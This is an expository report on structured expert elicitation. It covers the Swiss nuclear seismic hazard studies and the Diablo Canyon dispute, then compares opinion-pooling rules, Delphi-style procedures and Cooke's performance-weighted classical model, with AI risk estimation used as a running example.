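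The project's mean hazard estimates were generally lower than those of PEGASOS, although the medians were sometimes similar. At the Beznau plant, the strength of shaking on rock expected once in 10,000 years fell by 12%, 12%, 22% or 42%, depending on which of the four source teams' models the analysts used. The project was intended to reduce uncertainty, but the source teams' estimates of the average time between earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 within 50 kilometres of Gösgen moved further apart. In PEGASOS, they ranged from 2,500 to 7,000 years, with a combined mean of about 3,500. The new estimates ranged from 4,500 to 25,000 years, with a combined mean of about 9,000.

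### Why the regulator rejected the source model

The Swiss regulator, by then called ENSI, had followed the project from the start and made 396 review comments. In its final review, ENSI (2015) praised the ground-motion and soil work and found those models suitable for further use. But it rejected the source model and, with it, the project's hazard results.

Some of ENSI's objections were about procedure. By the second source workshop, in April 2009, it was clear that the source teams' choices did affect the hazard. ENSI repeatedly asked the managers to question the teams again in full, but the managers refused because the project was a refinement, not a new assessment. The teams finished in 2011. According to ENSI, they first saw the overall earthquake rates implied by their choices at a meeting in May 2013, when they could no longer change anything.

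ENSI also thought the four teams disagreed too much. For the source zone around the Leibstadt plant, two teams put more than 90% of their weight on a maximum magnitude below 6.1. A third team's distribution only began at 6, and the fourth's peaked at 7. Under the original SSHAC procedure, each team was supposed to represent the views of the same informed community, so ENSI expected their distributions to overlap more, though not to be identical.

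The strongest objection came from comparing the model with evidence of real earthquakes. For the Basel area, three teams estimated an average of 25,000 years between earthquakes of magnitude 6.5, and the fourth estimated 8,000. Their combined mean was 15,000. An earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 struck Basel in 1356. Geologists who dug trenches across the nearby Reinach fault found signs of five magnitude 6.5 earthquakes in roughly the past 12,000 years, which ENSI took to mean one about every 3,000 years. If such earthquakes happen at random and the true average interval is 15,000 years, the chance of five or more in 12,000 years is about one in 700.

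In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015) replied for the project that most of the teams had considered the trench evidence and judged it an unreliable guide to the Basel rate. These teams had still included rates like the one it suggested, but had also given significant weight to lower rates from the historical catalogue. The one in 700 figure depends on the geologists' reading of the trenches, so ENSI's comparison is strong evidence against the model only if the trench dates and magnitudes are roughly right.

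On the disagreement between teams, Abrahamson and Coppersmith replied that ENSI was using an outdated standard. NRC guidance from 2012 had already dropped the informed community as the goal, so the teams did not have to resemble one another. The teams had also drawn their source zones differently, which made their maximum magnitudes hard to compare. ENSI's rules, however, still specified the original 1997 procedure, and after years on the same study the regulator and the project had not agreed on what it should represent.

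Abrahamson and Coppersmith also denied that the teams had lacked feedback. They listed meetings and calculations from 2008 to 2011, and accused the reviewers of not following the work closely enough and of pushing their own technical preferences. The teams did receive a great deal of information about how their choices affected the hazard, but ENSI's complaint was specifically about the combined earthquake rates. The project replied that these were an intermediate product the experts did not need.

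The disagreement may be acceptable under the newer standard, but it creates a problem for Level 3 studies, which have a single team for each main model. As Hanks and colleagues explain, Level 3 assumes that a different team attending the same workshops would have produced a similar distribution. The Swiss source teams provide a rare test of that assumption, since all four had access to the same data and meetings. A Level 3 study would have put large Basel earthquakes 8,000 years apart if it had used one of these teams, and 25,000 years apart if it had used any of the other three. The ground-motion and soil panels did better, since ENSI found that the results did not depend strongly on any one expert or team in either panel.

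### The hazard that Switzerland adopted

ENSI replaced the rejected source model with one from the Swiss Seismological Service's 2015 hazard study and kept the project's other models. ENSI reported that in most cases the hybrid gave a higher hazard than either study it combined. On 26 May 2016 it ordered the plants to adopt these results, called ENSI-2015. Until then it had recognised an interim hazard from the Refinement Project, and Beznau had used that hazard to calculate its safety margins, according to a summary by ENSI (2015).

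The operators objected that the hybrid itself failed the regulator's requirement for a Level 4 study because its method and procedure were inconsistent, according to ENSI's reply to them (ENSI, 2016). The order went ahead, so after more than a decade of work by expert panels, the plants had to use a distribution that no panel had built. The operators had until 21 December 2018 to submit new calculations of how each floor of their buildings would shake, according to a later review (ENSI, 2021).

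The hybrid also weakens one of the project's main defences. Abrahamson and Coppersmith had argued that both the project's results and the Seismological Service's 2015 results were robust because they closely matched at all four sites. But if putting the Service's source model into the project's calculation raised the hazard, that source model must have implied a higher hazard than the project's own. If the hybrid was also higher than the Service's own result, the project's ground-motion and soil models must have predicted stronger shaking than the Service's did. The overall results matched because these differences cancelled out. The match was therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed, and the two studies also shared an earthquake catalogue, which the Service had compiled.

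### Diablo Canyon

Peter Bird, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that a SSHAC study in California did not properly use the results he presented at a 2012 workshop. The study was of Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). His results were computer models of how the region's crust is deforming, which he had prepared for a California earthquake forecast and for the national hazard model. The models included both strike-slip motion, in which blocks of crust slide past each other, and compression, which pushes one block up over another along a thrust fault.

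Bird (2024) testified to the state's utilities commission, on behalf of the campaign group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, that PG&E's 2015 Level 3 source model dealt almost entirely with strike-slip faults (*Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird*). He argues that compression contributes just as much to the area's earthquakes and that thrust faults, which shake the block above them especially hard, may lie at shallow depth beneath the Diablo Canyon plant. He cites the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, which he considers geologically similar to the hills around the plant.

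PG&E had estimated that earthquakes would damage a reactor core about 2.8 times in 100,000 years. Bird's figure is about 140 in the same period, which is 50 times higher. Over a 20-year licence extension, the chance of core damage is about 0.06% at PG&E's rate and about 2.8% at Bird's.

Bird says PG&E's updated assessment assumes that the hills rise as a rigid block without deforming inside, and that satellite measurements of ground movement don't help estimate the hazard at a particular site. He disputes both assumptions. The NRC had accepted PG&E's core-damage estimate in a draft environmental statement and classed the risk of severe accidents as small. When Bird supported a petition to shut the plant down, the NRC's review board gave a nearby fault less weight than he did and, he complains, adopted PG&E's assumptions. California's independent safety committee for the plant concluded in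 2024 that its seismic safety was fully adequate.

The NRC renewed Diablo Canyon's licences in April 2026 after a three-year review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), a letter urging legislators to keep the plant open. The licences now run to 2045, but the plant needs state approval to operate beyond 2030 (Santibañez-Molina, 2026, *Local, state officials urge CA lawmakers to extend Diablo Canyon operations*). In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom left that decision to the next administration (Velie, 2026, *Newsom won’t extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*).

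Bird may be wrong. He is one expert, testifying for opponents of the plant, and the NRC and the safety committee did not accept his estimate. But the gap between his rate and PG&E's is so large that the decision to exclude an interpretation matters a great deal. If a team gave Bird's rate a weight of 2% and PG&E's the other 98%, the mean would nearly double. SSHAC rules guarantee proponents a hearing and written reasons, but they don't guarantee that a proponent's view will get any weight. A regulator who looks only at the final distribution can't tell how close an excluded view came to being included.

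### What can be checked

Hanks and colleagues concede that the only way to verify a study's range would be to repeat the whole process with different experts, and perhaps different facilitators. Nobody had done this as of 2009. They are still convinced, from experience, that Level 3 and Level 4 studies represent the field well, but they acknowledge that a team can prove only that it followed the process.

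A second panel might also be hard to find. The United States has several dozen specialists in ground motion, but Hanks and colleagues count only five or six acknowledged leaders, who had by then appeared in one major study after another for 20 years or more. When two ground-motion experts resigned partway through the Swiss Refinement Project, its managers replaced them with one, and ENSI thought the project very fortunate to find that one. Hanks and colleagues answer that evaluators are not supposed to be a random sample, because their job is to assess everyone's models and not just their own. That answer holds if evaluators can set their own views aside, but ENSI observed that the Swiss ground-motion experts struggled to do so.

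Those who assess the procedure have often helped to run it. Coppersmith sat on the original committee, co-wrote the 2009 review, helped lead both Swiss studies and defended them in print. Abrahamson, who then worked for PG&E, also co-wrote the review and both defences of the Swiss studies. The most favourable assessments of SSHAC therefore come from people with a stake in it. This is no sign of bad faith, since few others know the subject as well.

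Earthquake records can't settle the question at the frequencies regulators care about. Over 50 years, the four Swiss sites provide a total of 200 site-years of observation. Shaking with an annual frequency of one in 10,000 at each site would occur an average of 0.02 times in that period. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the average would still be only 0.2, so 50 years without such shaking would be unsurprising in either case.

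Parts of a model are easier to test than the whole. The Refinement Project compared its ground-motion equations with historical accounts of shaking in Switzerland. It also adjusted them for small earthquakes, which removed a threefold over-prediction of the shaking recorded at magnitude 3. Earthquakes that small pose little danger to a nuclear plant, but the comparison shows that a set of published models can all need correcting for local conditions. Fault trenches and fragile rocks extend the record back thousands of years, although experts can disagree about how to interpret them.

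The best argument for the SSHAC process is that its documentation lets other people find mistakes. ENSI could trace much of the fall in the Swiss hazard to the source model, question the catalogue's 0.1 shift in magnitude, and replace that part of the calculation while keeping the rest. It would have had much less to examine if the project had published only an average of its experts' final answers. This is a good reason to document a study, but it is not evidence that the range is wide enough. ENSI had questioned the work on earthquake sources since 2009, but it examined the source model closely only after noticing that much of the fall in hazard came from the part of the study that had received the least effort.

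## How do pooling methods turn many expert opinions into one?

Pooling leaves much less to judgement than a SSHAC study does. The organisers choose a panel, ask everyone the same question and apply a stated rule to the answers. But they still have to choose the rule. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The three most common rules give pooled estimates of 50%, 49% and 60%.

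The linear pool, which gives 50%, is a weighted average of the probabilities. If expert *i* gives event *A* the probability *Pᵢ(A)* and has weight *wᵢ*, the pooled probability is

$$P(A) = \sum_i w_i P_i(A)$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If the third epidemiologist works mainly on other diseases and gets half the weight of each of the others, the pooled probability falls to 46%.

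The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible outcome *ω*, the analyst raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales so that the outcomes add up to 1:

$$P(\omega) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i}}{\sum_{\omega'} \prod_i P_i(\omega')^{w_i}}$$

For polio, this gives 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 against, which become 49% and 51% after rescaling. For a yes-or-no event, the rule amounts to averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Log odds measure the strength of evidence, so the result is the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is as strong as the panel's average, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains.

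The median is the middle answer, 60%.

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when some answers are close to zero, as estimates of catastrophic risk often are. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), pooling 0.1% and 50% with equal weights gives about 25% by the linear rule and about 3% by the logarithmic one. If nine of ten experts put a risk at 10% and the tenth puts it at one in a trillion, the linear pool is 9%, but the one very confident sceptic lowers the logarithmic pool to below 1%. If that sceptic says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the others think. If instead nine experts say one in a trillion and one says 10%, the linear pool is 1%, almost all of it from one person, and the logarithmic pool is about one in 80 billion.

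*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool with the case of someone who knows nothing about a subject, has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The linear pool gives the plain average, 5.5%, and the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%. If each expert's figure is equally likely to be the right one to use, the plain average follows from the laws of probability. This assumption fits poorly when each expert holds part of the evidence, because then neither figure is the right one.

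### Grouping outcomes and learning new facts

A pooling rule ought to give the same answer however the questionnaire divides up the outcomes. The linear pool does this, but the logarithmic pool doesn't. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other does the reverse. If the analyst pools all three outcomes logarithmically, the chance of no rain is about 51.5%, which neither forecaster believes. If the analyst first merges heavy and light rain into one outcome, the chance of no rain is 50%.

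Splitting an outcome into finer categories on a questionnaire can lower its logarithmically pooled probability but never raise it. If a survey listed AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control separately, the pooled probability of a catastrophe could be lower than if the survey had listed catastrophe as a single outcome, even if each expert's opinions were the same in both cases.

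The linear pool gives different answers depending on whether the analyst averages the experts' opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts put the chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack at 10% and 50%. A test then comes back positive, and both agree that this result is nine times as likely if the model has the ability. By Bayes' rule, both experts multiply their odds by nine, which gives 50% and 90%, and the average is 70%. If the analyst instead averages the original opinions to 30% and then updates, the answer is 79%. The logarithmic pool gives 75% in either order, a property called external Bayesianity.

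Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this should count heavily against the linear pool, because experts who gave the evidence a higher probability deserve more weight once it arrives. They cite a theorem by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that gives the size of the correction. Suppose a capable model passes the test 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. Before the test, the sceptical expert would have put the probability of a pass at 18%, and the other expert at 50%. If the analyst adjusts the experts' weights in proportion to these probabilities, to 26% and 74%, the weighted average of their updated opinions is 79%, the same as if the analyst had pooled before updating.

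No pooling formula is consistent under both grouping and new evidence unless it adopts one expert's opinions. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the statistician Dennis Lindley and others have replied that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so needn't behave like one. That is reasonable if the pool is only a summary. But a regulator who acts on the pooled figure is using it as a belief, and would have reason to worry if that figure depended on whether the panel met before or after a test.

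Neither rule reliably preserves independence, which matters for attacks or accidents with several steps. Suppose one expert thinks that each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing and another thinks 50%, and both believe that the failures are independent. The chance that both safeguards fail is 1% for the first expert and 25% for the second, and the average is 13%. But if an analyst averages the estimates for each safeguard first and then multiplies, the answer is 30% × 30%, or 9%. The higher figure makes sense because one safeguard failing is evidence that the pessimist is right, which makes the other more likely to fail too. An analyst who pools every step of a long attack separately ignores this connection at each step.

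The median has different weaknesses. If three experts spread their probabilities over three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, so the total is 90% rather than 100%. The median copes well with new evidence about a yes-or-no question, because experts who all update by the same factor stay in the same order. But it ignores how far away an outlier is. In the panel where four experts said one in 10,000 and the fifth said one in 100, the median would stay at one in 10,000 even if the fifth were certain of disaster. This limits the influence of an expert with unfounded views, but it equally limits the influence of one who has noticed something the others missed.

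### Where the disagreement goes

People often assume that averaging erases disagreement. If the experts give whole distributions for a quantity, such as a yearly loss or an attack's success rate, the linear pool keeps it. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the formula for equal weights:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

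Here *μᵢ* and *σᵢ²* are the mean and variance of expert *i*'s distribution, and *μ̄* is the average of the means. The first term is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. Suppose one expert thinks AI will raise an attack's success rate by 2 percentage points and another thinks 10, and each expert's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The pool has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1 + 16 = 17, so its standard deviation is about 4. Its graph has two separate humps, so the disagreement is easy to see.

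A SSHAC logic tree also takes a weighted average when it combines its branches. The two traditions therefore differ mainly in how a study arrives at the distributions and weights, and in whether it reports more than the mean.

Averaging quantiles, or percentiles, does lose the disagreement. The analyst averages the experts' 5th percentiles, then their medians, then their 95th percentiles. This is easy and needs no assumptions about the shape of anyone's distribution, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted it to combine epidemic forecasts. For the two experts above, it gives a bell curve centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1. Its 90% interval runs from 4.4 to 7.6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. The interval would be just as narrow if they disagreed ten times as much.

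Quantile averages also depend on the scale used. If two experts' median estimates of the damage are $1 million and $100 million, the average is $50.5 million, but averaging the logarithms gives $10 million. When experts differ by orders of magnitude, the choice of scale can matter more than any one expert's answer.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, quantile averages did better than the linear pool on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, even where the linear pool was already overconfident. Cooke compared the two rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered 580 test questions with known answers. A method failed if its probabilities fitted the true answers so badly that chance alone would produce such a mismatch less than 5% of the time. The quantile average failed in 28 of the 49 studies and the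 equal-weight linear pool in 2. But quantile averages were much narrower, and the two rules nearly tied, at 0.14 and 0.15, on a score that rewards both accuracy and narrowness.

Economic forecasters follow the same published figures and rarely disagree widely, which may be why narrow averages worked for them. A panel of AI experts is likely to disagree much more. Thresholds also tend to depend on the upper end of the distribution, so an interval that is too narrow is worse for setting them than one that is too wide.

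For a yes-or-no event, even the linear pool hides disagreement. Two experts who say 1% and 99% pool to 50%, and so do two who both say 50%. The variance formula still works, but the variance of a yes-or-no event depends only on its probability, so the total is 0.25 for both pairs. In the first pair, 0.24 of that comes from disagreement and 0.01 from the experts' own uncertainty, while in the second pair all of it comes from their own uncertainty. Someone who sees only "50%" can't tell these cases apart, although more research would probably help in the first and might be useless in the second.

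### Extremizing

Analysts sometimes push a pooled probability further towards 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. A common way to do it is to raise the pooled odds to a power *α* greater than 1:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each should now put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the group has seen two heads, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no one can work out the right pooled answer from the forecasts alone.

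The case for extremizing therefore depends on how much information the experts share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from very different sources need much more extremizing than forecasts from close collaborators, which need little. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) likewise recommend the logarithmic pool for experts who have the same information but interpret it differently. If the experts' information is entirely separate, they would multiply the probabilities without taking a root, so that several experts who independently reach 90% produce a pooled figure well above 90%.

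*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds a more mechanical reason. When a probability is near 0 or 1, random errors can be large in only one direction, so they pull an average towards the middle. This effect doesn't apply to the median, and arguably not to the average of log odds either.

Extremizing has improved forecasts of international politics, but it could be dangerous for rare catastrophes because it pushes small probabilities away from 50% and towards zero. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) instead describes extremizing as a push away from the prior, the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. For a rare event, a push away from the prior can be a push towards 50%. Suppose two experts started at one in a million, and separate pieces of evidence moved each of them to one in 1,000. Each piece multiplied the odds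 by about 1,000, so together they should multiply the odds by a million, and the right pooled probability is about 50%. The formula above, with *α* equal to 2, gives one in a million.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the further difficulty of choosing *α*. On political questions, an analyst can fit *α* to hundreds of past forecasts with known outcomes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. AI specialists also read many of the same papers and test results, so the assumption that they have separate information is doubtful.

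### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

A formula combines the experts' answers as they are. Several procedures are meant to improve the answers first, by having the experts learn from one another while keeping the loudest or most senior person from deciding the result.

Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is over. In an early trial, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five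 rounds, the highest was at most roughly twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the answers were accurate.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a shorter, modified version of Delphi. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. For a quantity, the expert also says how likely the range is to contain the truth.
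2. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss them. They compare evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Experts using IDEA don't have to agree. But for quantities, the last step is often to average their low, best and high values (quantile averaging), which can hide the disagreement the discussion was designed to allow. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate AI-assisted cyber risk, but combine the answers by simulation instead.

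In the Sheffield method, or SHELF, experts agree on a distribution instead of combining their judgements with a formula. It usually involves four to eight experts, a figure the blog Healthcare Economist attributes to the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who helped develop the method. Each expert first makes judgements privately, for example by dividing the possible values into four ranges that seem equally likely or by placing counters in columns to build a rough graph. The group then reviews everyone's judgements and discusses why they differ.

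In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) reduces several opinions to one distribution by asking the experts to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their judgements and listening to their discussion. The group settles on probabilities for a few values, and the facilitator fits a curve to them. An expert who is sure the answer is low can keep that belief and still accept that the observer would take the opposing argument seriously. This resembles the SSHAC request that experts describe the range of views in their field, but the SHELF observer has heard only the few people in the room, so the observer's view leaves out any school of thought that the group left out.

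### Whether discussion helps

Discussion can improve a group's average in one way and damage it in another. If *θ* is the true value and *x̄* is the average of the answers *xᵢ*, then

$$(\bar{x} - \theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

When a group's answer is the average of its members' answers, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. Suppose the truth is 25 and two people answer 10 and 30. Their average squared error is 125 and the variance is 100, so the group's answer of 20 has a squared error of 25. If discussion brings people's answers closer together without making them individually more accurate, the variance shrinks and the group's error grows.

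In a Zurich experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They paid 144 students to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime over five rounds, and showed only some of them the others' estimates between rounds. Those students gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's estimates did not clearly improve. Someone who didn't know the correct answers could not tell this conformity from growing agreement among experts.

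Joaquin Navajas and colleagues got a much better result in 2018 from a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. In a forecasting tournament on world politics run for US intelligence, Barbara Mellers and colleagues also found that people assigned to teams forecast more accurately than people working alone. Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi beat a plain average of separate answers, two in which it lost and two in which they tied.

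The Zurich students saw only numbers, while the Buenos Aires groups could explain how they had reached theirs. That probably accounts for part of the difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways. This supports having experts share their reasons before revising their estimates in private. But all of these results come from questions with checkable answers, and the tournament forecasters could learn from their mistakes as events unfolded. A panel estimating the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe would get no such feedback, so it could become more confident each round with nothing to correct it.

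Analysts should not extremize forecasts that experts make after sharing their evidence in discussion. Those forecasts no longer rest on separate evidence, so extremizing would count the same evidence several times.

### Reasons to pool, and their limits

The usual argument for pooling is that individual errors cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, note that combining several people's predictions is often more accurate than relying on one. But only the errors that experts don't share can cancel. If *n* unbiased experts each have an error variance of *σ²*, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

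$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces the variance to 55% of a single expert's, and averaging a million reduces it only to about 50%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. AI experts who rely on the same few capability tests will share any errors in those tests, so adding more of them to a panel may achieve little.

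Pooling also gives a company a single number to compare with its risk threshold, which is easier than comparing five incompatible reports with it. Anyone who has the experts' answers and the pooling rule can reproduce the calculation. But a different panel, or a different rule applied to the same panel, might produce a very different number. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, say that no single process is best in all circumstances. They describe the combined distribution as ideally a summary of current expert opinion, which is a more modest claim than saying it measures the risk. Some critics think that the opinions of experts who disagree deeply shouldn't be combined at all.

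The last argument for a fixed rule is that nobody can reduce an expert's influence after seeing an inconvenient answer, which is an advantage when a company is assessing its own product. In a SSHAC study, by contrast, an integration team can exclude a model or cut its weight, and outsiders have to trust its reasons. But with a fixed rule, someone still has to choose the panel, word the question, divide up the outcomes and pick the rule, and each of those choices can change the result a lot.

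Organisers can limit this by publishing all their choices before they collect any answers. But Budnitz and colleagues listed rules fixed in advance as one of the faults of older seismic studies. An equal-weight rule would have given the seismologist who was certain of intensity XII earthquakes the same weight as every other expert, and nobody would have had the authority to change that.

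## Does weighting experts by their accuracy work, and can AI experts be scored?

A rule fixed in advance can give experts different weights. Roger Cooke's classical model, the best-known form of performance weighting, weights experts by their scores on test questions with known answers. It might have reduced the influence of the seismologist who was certain of intensity XII earthquakes, without a facilitator having to overrule anyone. But no AI catastrophe has happened yet to supply such questions.

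### How the classical model scores an expert

Besides the questions the study is meant to answer, the analyst asks the experts a set of seed questions from their own field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For every question, each expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

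The calibration score measures how far the results depart from those shares. If *pᵢ* is the expected share of answers in interval *i* and *sᵢ* is the share that actually fell there, the relative information is

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions with these results:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to *I* |
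|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Above the 95th | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.28 |

The contributions add up to about 0.53. The analyst multiplies this by twice the number of questions, which gives 10.6. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a figure at least that high by chance, which is about 0.014 using the chi-squared approximation with three degrees of freedom. The score is low because half the true answers fell outside this expert's 90% ranges, when only about one in ten should have.

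Higher scores are better, but with ten questions the highest possible score is about 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in each outer interval. The score also depends heavily on the number of questions. The same shares over 20 questions would give a score of about 0.0001.

Calibration alone is easy to game. An expert who always gives enormous ranges, with half the answers on each side of the median, still scores about 0.55 on ten questions. The model therefore has a second score, for information, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, extends it by 10%, and treats all the values in it as equally likely (or all their logarithms, if the quantity spans orders of magnitude). The information score compares the expert's distribution with this flat background:

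$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

where *rᵢ* is the share of the background that lies in interval *i*. On a background from 0 to 100, an expert with percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, and one with percentiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores about 0.23.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If the narrow expert has the calibration score of 0.014 from the table and the wide one has 0.83, the products are 0.016 and 0.19, so the wide expert gets 92% of the weight. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that calibration commonly varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information varies much less.

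Finally, the model gives no weight to any expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.05 would remove the narrow expert. The model has a cut-off because, with a suitable one, experts can maximise their expected score in the long run only by reporting what they really believe. The theory requires a positive cut-off but doesn't set its level (Cooke, 2008, *Response to discussants*). The statistician Simon French suggested trying different cut-offs, pooling the remaining experts each time, scoring each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the cut-off whose pool scores best.

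### Testing the weights on new questions

Analysts had carried out 45 commissioned studies with the classical model by 2006, and Colson and Cooke examined 33 more from the years up to March 2015. The 33 studies had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. The best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst's.

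Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and the combined score (calibration times information) was typically more than three times as high. This comparison favors performance weights because researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to evaluate the result. A fair test would use the answers to the real questions, but those are rarely available. Researchers instead hold back some seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and test the pool on those held back.

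Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the model would perform on such a test. Cooke replied with his own test in the same journal issue. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, then tested the model on a larger set of studies. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran the most exhaustive test, which Colson and Cooke adapted.

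| Test | Seed questions held back | Performance weights against equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 14 studies | One at a time | Better in 9 |
| Cooke, 13 studies | One half, then the other | Better in 20 of 26 runs |
| Lin and Cheng, 40 studies | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 62 studies | Every possible split | Better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 33 studies | 20%, in every combination | Better in 26 |

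Both unfavourable results come from holding back one question at a time, and Cooke has a good argument that this is unfair. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave the observed results, the two get equal weights and the pool correctly gives heads 50%. If the tester holds back one tail, the remaining tosses include an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the pool gives tails only 32%. Holding back a head likewise makes the pool give heads only 32%. Whichever toss the tester removes, the weights shift towards the expert who was worse at predicting it.

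Cooke's test is slightly weaker than he thought. He gives the probability of 20 or more wins in 26 as 0.0012 if the methods were equally good, but that is the probability of 21 or more. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, and the runs aren't fully independent because they come in pairs that share the same experts. Colson and Cooke's 26 wins in 33 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. Cooke invented the model and helped write the most favourable assessments of it, but the record still favours performance weights over equal ones.

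On held-back questions, the performance-weighted pools scored better overall than the equal-weight pools because they were about twice as informative. Their calibration scores were lower, about 75% as high when 80% of the seed questions went into setting the weights. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, since a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is trivial compared with the differences between experts. That is fair for someone who wants a usefully narrow estimate, but less so for a regulator setting a threshold. With ten seed questions, this test also leaves only two for judging the pool, and two answers can reveal very little about the ends of a distribution.

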